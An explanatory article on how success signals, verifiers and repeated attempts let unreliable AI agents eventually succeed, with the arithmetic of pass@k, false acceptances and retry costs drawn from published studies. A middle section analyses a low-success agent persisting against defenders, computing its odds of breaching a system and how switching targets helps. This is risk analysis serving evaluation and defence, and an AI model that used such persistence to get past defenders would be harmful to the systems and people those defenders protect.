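# Success signals and repeated attempts: when an unreliable AI agent eventually succeeds

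## What is a success signal, and why does it matter for an unreliable agent?

A success signal is anything an agent can observe that differs depending on whether its attempt at a task worked. Success signals matter for AI agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a task over many steps, because these agents often fail and running them again often takes few resources. The value of another run, whether the second or the sixtieth, depends largely on whether the agent can recognise a success.

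An agent has to find the right code among twenty. It picks one at random each time and keeps no record of its earlier picks, so every guess has a one in twenty chance of being right. It first faces a lock that opens when the code is right, and it stops once the door opens. On average, this takes 20 guesses. The chance that 60 guesses in a row are all wrong is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the agent has about a 95% chance of opening the door within 60 tries.

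If the same agent instead uses a web form that accepts any entry without indicating whether it is right, there is still a 95% probability that the right code is among its first 60 entries, and on average about three of the 60 are right. But if someone asks the agent for the code, it can only name one of its entries at random, so its chance of being right is one in twenty, the same as after its first guess. If the agent crossed off used codes, it would be certain to enter the right one within twenty tries, but it still could not say which one was right.

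Some successes take effect even if the agent never learns of them, as when the right code makes the form release a payment. Without a signal, though, the agent can't stop at the right moment, pick out the good result from the bad ones, or build a next step on it.

### Attempts and verifiers

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which passes the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and the software together. An attempt, also called a trial, sample or rollout, is one run of the agent at a task, or at one step of a task, that ends in success or failure. It can be a single guess or a long session with dozens of tool calls.

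The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat each attempt as the toss of a biased coin, with a bias specific to the agent and the task. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by running the agent N times and dividing the number of successes by N.

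An agent's average success rate over many tasks can mislead anyone who wants to know how much retries will help. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, which matches neither task. Ten independent attempts at a task with a 35% success rate would include at least one success 98.7% of the time. With the actual mix of tasks, ten attempts per task include at least one success only 92% of the time, because most of the work is the harder task.

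A success signal is evidence of whether an attempt worked, and a verifier is any procedure that uses this evidence to accept or reject the attempt. Unit tests are verifiers that run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. A proof checker is also a verifier, as is a second language model that reads the work and judges it. In the lock example, the signal is the bolt moving, and the verifier can be as simple as a pull on the handle.

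Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is a failed attempt that the verifier passes. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score a conversation partly by comparing the shop's or airline's final database with the state it should be in. They acknowledge that an agent can reach the right state and still break the rules, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. A false rejection is a successful attempt that the verifier fails. Anthropic describes a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place, so a working script saved elsewhere fails. An agent that retries until something passes will stop at a false acceptance even though the task isn't done, whereas a false rejection usually makes it try again.

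### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators report repeated attempts in two ways whose names look almost identical. Pass@k, also known as coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For independent attempts at one task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With one attempt both equal p. After that they move apart fast, as ten attempts show:

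| Per-attempt success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | above 99.99% | 5.6% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90.4% |

In practice p is unknown, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting an estimate of it straight into the formula for pass@k gives a biased answer. They instead run the agent n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. The probability that k runs chosen at random from the n contain no success is C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate of pass@k is one minus that probability. With 10 runs and 2 successes, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

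All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same across them. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states this condition for pass^k, and it also applies to pass@k. If an agent makes the same wrong assumption every time, sixty attempts are little more likely to produce a success than one.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls pass@k exponentially forgiving. He observes that a twenty-sided die that does something useful on only 5% of rolls has a 99.4% chance of "passing" at least once in 100 rolls. This criticism is fair for products, since a customer who receives one answer has only the 5% chance. It applies much less to an agent trying to open a lock, because the agent can fail 99 times and lose only time.

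The disagreement arises because finding a correct result is different from recognising it. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to the best of k results as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between coverage, which is whether any attempt was correct, and precision, which is whether the correct one can be identified. Coverage alone is easy to achieve in principle, since a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will eventually produce the right one, given unlimited attempts. An agent with a perfect verifier achieves pass@k, while one that must choose blindly among its results achieves only p, however many it has produced. Most real verifiers are somewhere in between, and Brown and colleagues measured a wide gap between coverage and correct selection on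 problems that lack an automatic checker.

### Where the signal comes from, and when

Many benchmarks have excellent verifiers that the agent under test can't use. Yao and colleagues, for example, hide the correct final state of the database from the agent, so only the experimenters can check whether an attempt worked. A high pass@k on such a benchmark shows that the agent can find correct answers, but not whether it could identify which answer to keep when working on its own.

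A success signal can come from the world, as when a door opens, a program runs or a file appears, or it can be only the agent's own opinion of its work. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may finish with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's judgement of its own work can be correct, but the checker often relies on the same information as the worker, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats as the central difficulty of verification. An agent that misunderstood the request when it did the work is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks the work. It does better if it gathers fresh evidence, by querying the database or running the code, because its verdict then rests on something outside its own reasoning.

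Silence is also an unreliable signal. Wang and colleagues warn against treating it as failure, since a response can get lost after the action has gone through. The agent at the silent form faces this uncertainty after every entry. If it assumes failure and tries again, it may repeat something that already worked. In a setting that keeps the effects of earlier attempts, such as a payment system, the repetition itself causes damage.

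The timing of the signal also matters. Suppose the lock has three dials with twenty positions each and opens only when all three are right. A random guess succeeds one time in 8,000, so an agent that guesses at random needs 8,000 tries on average. Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches its right position. The agent can then set one dial at a time, which takes an average of 20 tries per dial and 60 for the whole lock. The agent is no more skilled than before, but getting a signal after each step instead of only at the end reduces the average number of tries by a factor of more than 100.

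### Error compounding

The three-dial lock is a small case of error compounding, in which the chance of finishing a task falls as the number of steps that must all go right grows. In the simplest case, a task has n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of a clean run is then p^n. This is the same formula as pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of repeated attempts at it. In the usual example, which Wang and colleagues give, each step has a 99% chance of success. The chance of a clean run falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 0.7% at 500 steps.

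In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. The limit is roughly ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, so long tasks that look hopeless at one error rate can look feasible at a slightly lower one.

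Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume that accuracy stays constant from step to step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. But Wang and colleagues call p^n "only a baseline", because agents can recover from errors and errors can depend on one another, so the true figure may be well above or below the formula's. Success signals affect whether an agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that can see that a step has failed, and can return to a checkpoint (a saved state that it has accepted as correct), may try the step again. Without a signal, it carries the mistake forward.

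### Why the question bears on risk

People who deploy agents for useful work mostly care about consistency. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds wants every refund right, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with this kind of work in mind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@k as a measure of best-case capability and pass^k as a measure of strict consistency. The paper argues that an average success rate hides much of what a deployer needs to know, such as whether the agent fails on a fixed set of tasks or unpredictably on all of them.

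For some harms, an agent's best attempt is the one that matters. Someone who wants to break into a computer system often needs to get in only once and can fail many times first. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, raises this objection to how evaluators report cyber capabilities. A 1% success rate suggests a weak model, but each attempt may cost so little that an attacker can afford several hundred or even several thousand. At that rate, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that cybersecurity tasks often have "built-in success signals", so the attacker gets clear feedback when an exploit works and can improve quickly from one attempt to the next.

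An agent too unreliable for clerical work can therefore still be dangerous as a burglar with the same p. But to eventually succeed, an agent that usually fails must be able to keep trying and have some chance of success. A lock that shuts permanently after three wrong codes limits the agent from the opening example to a 14% chance, however clearly the lock signals success. An alarm that brings a guard after the first wrong code limits it to little more than 5%. If p is zero because the agent lacks a necessary skill, more attempts won't help unless it learns from its failures.

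## When does retrying turn a low success rate into eventual success?

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. As long as p is above zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so an agent with no limit on its attempts will eventually succeed.

Let A be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the agent starts over and needs another A attempts on average. So A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p.

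At the lock with twenty codes, the agent needs no more than 14 guesses more than half the time, but a few very unlucky runs raise this average to 20. When p is small, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3/p attempts, three times the average.

If each attempt costs a, including the cost of checking it, and the agent stops at its first success, a success costs a/p on average. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change this figure. An agent that gives up after k failures succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average, which is still 1/p attempts per success. With p = 5% and a limit of 20, the agent succeeds 64% of the time and makes 12.8 attempts on average, or 20 per success.

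For someone who can tolerate failed attempts, the ratio of price per attempt to success rate is therefore what matters. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time at one cent an attempt costs 50 cents per success on average, while one that succeeds half the time at a dollar an attempt costs two dollars.

This arithmetic applies to a real agent only if the agent recognises its success, the task is within its reach, and a failure leaves it able to try again.

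### The agent has to recognise its success

An agent that has to pick blindly among its k results, like the one at the silent web form, still succeeds only with probability p. This holds even if the attempts depend on one another, because on average kp of the k results are successes. Making k attempts also multiplies the cost by k, so each success costs ka/p on average.

Brown and colleagues measured both sides of this in 2024. They gave two of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 independent attempts at every problem in four collections. Two collections contain math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), one contains formal proofs, and one contains competitive programming problems (CodeContests). A fifth collection, SWE-bench Lite, contains real bug reports from software projects. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 attempts at each report,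 and each attempt was a complete session of reading and editing code. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and settings, so they differed only because of randomness in the model's output.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude, and some of the weakest models gained the most. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same agent software, solved 26.70% for $51.

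These models are long obsolete, and their scores don't show what agents can do now. The contrast between problems with and without an automatic check remains more relevant. On SWE-bench Lite, the projects' own unit tests identified the successful attempts, so every gain in coverage meant more solved issues. MATH has no such check. Coverage of the MATH problems rose from 82.9% to 98.44% as the number of attempts with the smaller Llama model increased from 100 to 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer without knowing it, by majority vote among the attempts, by the score of a reward model (a separate model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

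Majority voting stalls when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts and one wrong answer in 10%, more attempts only make the wrong answer's lead more certain. The right answer was that rare for some of the problems. The reward model's failure was more avoidable, because the rare correct attempts usually contained sound reasoning that a better judge could have recognized. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller model's worked solutions that ended in the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model seldom solved. A stronger model than the 2024 reward model would presumably close part of the gap, though any judge makes some errors.

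### The task has to be within the agent's reach

If every SWE-bench Lite issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, then by the formula five attempts would solve 58% of them and 250 would solve practically all. Five attempts actually solved under 30%, and 250 solved 56%. Because the attempts were independent, the shortfall has to come from differences between the issues. The model solves some nearly every time and others very rarely or never.

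An average success rate hides this. Take three groups of tasks, each with an average success rate of 10%, and suppose that a perfect verifier recognises every success:

| Group | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | practically 100% |
| Half the tasks at 20%, half at 0% | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| A tenth of the tasks at 100%, the rest at 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

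The first column doesn't distinguish these agents. Retrying never helps the agent in the bottom row, because it either has the skill a task needs or lacks it. Brown and colleagues found such a case when they tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on the CodeContests problems. None of the models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

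Repeated runs of the same task show which row an agent is closer to. METR, a research non-profit, tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long a skilled human needs for each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, which included repeated runs of the same system on the same task. They looked at how often a system's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed.

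The comparison is a simple statistical model in which a system's chance of success depends only on the task's human time. The logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of the human time. Two tasks that both take a person half an hour therefore have the same p, and each run succeeds independently with that probability. Under these assumptions, about 60% of the sets should be unanimous, but 83% were unanimous in the data.

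The most natural explanation is that tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for an AI system. The true success rates on individual tasks would then be closer to 0% or 100% than estimates based on human time, and retrying would help less than expected from the average rate. But the runs might also fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the computers that ran a whole batch.

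Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for such an effect in the same METR data. The paper is mainly about hazard rates, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, but its argument depends on how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the agent either always or never solves a given task, two runs both succeed as often as one run does. If all tasks of a given length have the same success rate, two runs both succeed at the square of that rate. For the three groups in the table, the probability of two successes in two runs is 1%, 2% and 10% from top to bottom. Two runs per task are therefore enough to tell the groups apart, given enough tasks.

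Zhao then compared pairs of runs from the same batch, which started close together in time, with pairs from different batches. If shared faults made runs agree, same-batch pairs should agree more often. The estimated excess correlation was −0.037 in METR's newer data release and 0.008 in the older one, both statistically compatible with zero. This is weak evidence against shared faults, because the test would detect a true excess of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time and can't detect a cause that all batches share. Differences in difficulty remain the likelier explanation for most of the agreement, but the test doesn't establish this.

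The 83% includes sets in which the agent succeeded every time and needs no retries, so it isn't the share of tasks on which retries are useless. An agent may also still solve a task after several failures in a row, since an agent with a 5% success rate fails six times in a row in 74% of cases.

The same formula also gives the highest success rate compatible with a run of failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, that limit is 26% after ten failures and about 3% after a hundred. An evaluator who runs each task a few times therefore can't distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that seldom does. The difference matters when an agent is free to retry, because one that seldom succeeds can still be expected to succeed eventually.

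### A failure has to leave the agent able to try again

A resettable environment can be returned to its starting state between attempts. *FC-SWE*, a method for training coding agents from Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, relies on such resets. Whenever the agent's code change fails its tests, the software around the agent restores the whole code repository to its original state before the next attempt, so that no stray files or running processes carry over. Before this training, a model with only four billion parameters solved 27.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (another collection of real software issues) on its first attempt and 61.1% within eleven attempts. It used the benchmark's own tests to determine when to stop, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

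A lasting-state environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts. A sent message stays sent, and a guard who has heard one wrong code at the door is alert for another. Besides using up resources, a failed attempt can therefore lower p for later attempts or end the campaign (the whole series of attempts at one goal).

The simplest version of this is a race between succeeding and being stopped. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability c. Let E be the probability of eventual success. The agent succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise it fails but survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and is then back at the start with the same chance E as before. So E = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)E, and solving for E gives

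E = p / (p + (1 − p)c).

With p = 5%, the agent eventually succeeds 34% of the time if each failure carries a 10% risk of ending the campaign, and 84% of the time if the risk is 1%. Other combinations look like this:

| Per-attempt success rate | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% |

Without the risk of being stopped, every agent in this table would eventually succeed, and they would differ only in how long they took. When c is above zero, the per-attempt success rate also affects whether they succeed. The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by c. If a failure becomes ten times less likely to get the agent stopped, its odds of eventual success rise tenfold, whatever p is. To hold an agent with a 5% success rate to an even chance of eventual success, a defender has to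 stop it after about one in 19 of its failures, while one in 99 is enough for an agent with a 1% success rate.

Real defenders don't respond with a constant probability. A second alarm in one night is more suspicious than the first, so c may rise with each failure. A defender may also fix the weakness the agent was probing, which reduces p to zero without stopping the agent. In both cases, the formula overestimates the agent's chance of success. It can also underestimate that chance, because an agent that has to give up on one door may be able to try another. With p = 5% and c = 10%, an agent that can start again at each of five separate doors gets through at least one of them 88% of the time, if the guards don't warn one another. So even when the defenders at each door remember failures, the situation is still close to resettable for an agent that doesn't mind which door it opens.

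Recognizing success also matters because an agent that overlooks it will keep trying. If the environment resets between attempts, this only wastes the next attempt, but if changes persist, the agent either keeps risking being stopped after it has already succeeded or repeats an action that should happen only once.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested the danger of repeating actions. In their simulated business system, an agent had to either create a customer record, mark it active and send exactly one welcome message, or record an invoice. The simulator injected faults that made the outcome of an action unclear. A request could time out after it was sent, so the agent received an error even though the action might have taken effect. A change could also take a while to become visible, or only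 part of it could go through. One version of the agent retried after an error. The other first checked whether the result was already there, and retried only if it was missing.

At the highest fault level, blind retrying duplicated actions in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. Checking before retrying reduced both rates to 20%. It also raised the share of customer jobs that ended in the correct state from 64% to 100%. The invoice job had little room for improvement because blind retrying already got it right 96% of the time.

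The experiment is small, with 25 runs for each combination of job, fault level and method, and at most one retry per action. The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but in its own results two of the six reductions, for the customer job at the low and medium fault levels, fall just short of the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the agent that checked first also labelled each action with a key that lets a server recognise and ignore a repeated request, and the blind version did not.

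A separate test on the customer job helps isolate the effect of checking. Blind retrying completed about 58% of the jobs, checking followed by a retry about 72%, and checking without ever retrying about 80%. With so few runs, the gap between the last two may be chance, and Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call their performance comparable. But the result fits the reasoning that when the outcome is unclear, checking the state of the world is more useful than trying again.

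Their check can also return "unknown", in which case the agent waits and checks again. A change that isn't visible yet looks exactly like a failure, so an agent that has to choose between "worked" and "failed" too early will sometimes repeat an action that already succeeded.

### Whether to start afresh or show the agent its failed attempt

The formulas so far assume that attempts are independent and have the same p. An agent that remembers its failures could do better. With the twenty door codes, crossing off each code after trying it cuts the average number of tries from 20 to 10.5. Experiments so far have been mostly discouraging about whether language models improve in a similar way when their instructions include the failed attempt and the reason it failed.

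Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied this in theorem proving with Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. That makes recognition of success about as reliable as it ever gets. They used two models, Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs. The test set contained 167 difficult competition problems for the first and 137 of the same problems for the second. For each problem Li and Li took one failed proof by the same model. They then gave the model four independent attempts under each of several conditions, which differed in what the instructions contained, and counted the problems that it solved at least once:

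| What the model saw besides the problem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its own failed proof and the checker's error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

In every condition below the top row, the model was also told that an earlier attempt had failed, and none of these conditions beat a fresh start. Seeing its own failed proof cut each model's successes by more than half. Adding the error message restored nearly all of the lost successes for Qwen and none for DeepSeek-Prover. Qwen solved five fewer problems with informed repairs than with fresh starts, but that gap is too small to mean much, and the success rates per attempt were almost the same. DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 problems with fresh starts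 and 12 with informed repairs.

Copying may explain part of the harm. When shown their own failed proofs, Qwen reproduced them exactly in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When shown a failed proof of another theorem, the models reproduced their own earlier failures in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively. Lean's checker will reject the same proof again, so every exact copy is a wasted attempt.

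Li and Li don't claim that copying caused the drop in success, and one of their results is evidence against that simple explanation. For Qwen, nearly all of the drop came from 50 problems whose failed proof was in an older version of the Lean language. On the other 117 problems, Qwen copied almost as often, but seeing the failed proof made little difference to its success rate. However, Qwen solved so few of those problems under any condition that there was little room for a drop.

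Building on failed attempts still worked less well than starting fresh when the models had many more attempts. In a second experiment, with 11 problems for each model, Li and Li let a history of failed proofs and error messages build up over as many as 64 attempts. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of these series, compared with 62.8% when it made 64 fresh starts. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5%, compared with 75.3% with fresh starts. With so few problems, the difference for Qwen could be due to chance.

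Each repair attempt also included its history, so Qwen's input was about 9,100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt, compared with 115 for a fresh start. Repair therefore raised a in the cost per success, a/p, without raising p. When Li and Li gave both methods the same total number of tokens, repair still had no advantage.

The Lean results come from two fairly small models, given plain instructions and tested on problems chosen for their difficulty. Li and Li mention a theorem-proving agent by Requena and colleagues that does better by refining its proofs than by starting over. That agent uses frontier models, can search a library of known results, and manages what the model sees of its earlier work instead of pasting in the raw failed attempt. So the Lean results are evidence against one simple way of using a failed attempt, but they don't rule out better ones.

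Training can also teach a model to use its failures. Liufu and colleagues gave models a second attempt at software tasks they had failed, either from a fresh start or with the failed code and test results in view. Their untrained four-billion-parameter model solved 13.7% of these tasks from a fresh start and 11.6% with the failure in view. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which included no practice at recovering from failures, the figures were 18.6% and 15.7%, so seeing the failure still lowered the success rate. After training that did include such practice, the model solved 17.0% from a fresh start and 19.0% with the failure in view.

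The benefit came from the test results. Given only its failed code, the trained model solved 15.7% of tasks, fewer than with a fresh start. Similarly, for Qwen, the failed proof was harmful alone but nearly harmless alongside its error message. The reversal is only two percentage points and comes from a single trained model. Liufu and colleagues also chose which version of that model to report partly by its results on 100 of the 500 test tasks.

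For most current models, the evidence therefore favours a fresh start after a failure, as long as they sometimes solve the task. If p is zero, only something new can help, such as an error message, a tool or a different model.

However, restarting the model doesn't undo its earlier actions. A prover loses little by restarting without a record of a rejected proof, but an agent that restarts without a record of a payment it sent may send it again. When actions have lasting effects, the agent can discard its failed reasoning but must keep a record of what it did.

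## What happens when the agent misjudges whether it succeeded?

How often an agent stops at a wrong result depends on three probabilities: p, that an attempt produces a right result; t, that the verifier accepts a right result; and f, that the verifier accepts a wrong one. Each attempt has probability pt of producing a right result that the verifier accepts, and probability (1 − p)f of producing a wrong result that the verifier accepts. Otherwise the verifier rejects the result and the agent tries again.

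The share of accepted results that are right, q, is therefore

q = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. After a rejection the agent is back where it started, so a result that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but they raise the chances of accepting a right result and a wrong one in the same proportion. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent ends up with a right result only with probability q. This limit disappears only if f is zero, as with a door that opens only for the right code.

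If a verifier accepts 95% of right results and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent succeeds on half of its attempts, 95% of the accepted results are right. If the agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts, only 16% of the accepted results are right. In 10,000 attempts, that agent produces 100 right results, of which 95 pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. A medical test for a rare disease has the same problem, because healthy people so far outnumber sick people that most positive results come from them. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong results, about ten of the 9,900 would pass, and 91% of the accepted results would be right.

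With t fixed at 95%, the share of accepted results that are right depends on p and f as follows:

| Per-attempt success rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

When p and f are both small and about equal, roughly half of the accepted results are correct. A verifier that works well for a competent agent can therefore be nearly useless for one that seldom succeeds. It also makes that agent stop too early. With p = 1% and f = 5%, the agent accepts a result after 17 attempts on average, but needs 100 on average to produce a correct one.

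The same formula in terms of odds is

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × t / f.

A check multiplies the odds that a result is right by t/f, which is 19 in the example. If a verifier accepts right and wrong results equally often, t/f is 1 and its approval leaves those odds unchanged. Such a verifier can still appear to work. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe one on their own company's platform, where a language model scored sets of training data for diversity. It was supposed to mark down sets in which a few starting tasks dominated, but it gave a score of 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and no error message. Wang and Qi recommend testing a verifier by removing the property it should measure and seeing whether the score changes.

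### Why false rejections usually cost less

If f is zero, false rejections only slow the agent down. It needs 1/(pt) attempts on average, so a verifier that rejects half of the right results doubles the average number of attempts, but every accepted result is still right. If f is above zero, false rejections also lower q, because after each one the agent tries again and may accept a wrong result. This effect is usually small. With p = 1%, t = 95% and f = 0.1%, raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point lowers q from 90.6% to 90.5%, while raising the false acceptance rate by the same amount lowers q to 47%.

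In an experiment reported in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) randomly told coding agents that correct work had failed a check. The work was still correct after about 98% of the needless rounds of repairs that followed. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the project completion rate by at most two percentage points. But false alarms added up over a project of 20 requests, and wrongly rejecting half of correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit of telling agents about their real mistakes.

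False rejections are more serious when the verifier rejects every correct result the agent can produce. Then t is zero, and retrying never leads to a correct acceptance.

A search that discards unfinished work has a similar weakness. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a verifier score partial solutions to math problems and continued only with the best ones. The verifier was a trained model, and two small models wrote the solutions. With one complete solution per word problem, search guided by one kind of verifier solved over 20 percentage points more problems than plain repeated attempts. With 32 solutions per problem it solved about five points fewer, and on the harder MATH problems it fell nearly 30 points behind. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they traced, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution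 that could still have led to the right answer. Plain repeated attempts avoid this loss because they don't discard partial solutions.

### When a second check helps

An agent can reduce false acceptances by checking each result twice and accepting only those that pass both times. If the errors of the two checks are independent, a right result passes both with probability t² and a wrong one with probability f². For the agent that succeeds on 1% of its attempts, with t = 95% and f = 5%, a second check raises q from 16% to 78%, and a third raises it to 99%. Extra checks also cause more false rejections, since only 86% of right results pass all three.

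If both checks make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. More realistically, their mistakes partly overlap. If one wrong result in a hundred passes every available check, f can't fall below 1%, and q stays at or below about 50% for this agent however many checks it runs.

Wang and Qi's measurements suggest that a language model acting as a judge can make the same mistake on nearly every attempt at a task. They compared a judge with a program that inspects the final database on 80 runs of simulated airline customer service, four runs for each of 20 tasks. The judge accepted 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones. All four false acceptances came from one task and all eight false rejections came from two others, so the judge was wrong about every run of those three tasks. The rates are uncertain with only 20 tasks, but the clustering matters more for retrying,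 because an agent that faces the task on which the judge accepts wrong work will stop at its first attempt. Asking the judge again would probably produce the same verdict.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. From these they estimated the share of accepted programs that were correct, which is also the highest accuracy a model could reach with unlimited attempts.

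In a typical false acceptance, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, the share that was right fell below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Those models couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts a lower q for a lower p even if the tests are equally likely to pass any model's wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well, and so write more fragile programs that happen to pass.

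Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a user should allow if wrong programs do damage. They counted each correct accepted program as a gain of 1, each wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8, and the attempts themselves as no loss. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison. Across the range of losses, the best limit was often below ten, and it was zero when the loss was large enough.

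There is a best number of attempts because, when tasks vary in difficulty, the share of accepted results that are right falls on later attempts. For any single task, q is the same on the first attempt and the fiftieth. But across a mixture of tasks, the agent soon finishes the easy ones, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where p is lower and most accepted results are wrong. Suppose the agent succeeds on 50% of attempts at half the tasks and on 1% at the other half, with the same verifier as before (t = 95%, f = 5%). Of the results that pass on the first attempt, 87% are right, compared with 37% on the sixth and 18% on the tenth.

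If a wrong result does L times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than L/(1 + L) of the results that pass on that attempt are right. For L = 4, the threshold is 80%. In the mixture, 81% of passing results are right on the second attempt and 72% on the third, so the agent should give up after two attempts even if another would use no resources. If wrong results do no harm, the threshold is zero and more attempts never hurt.

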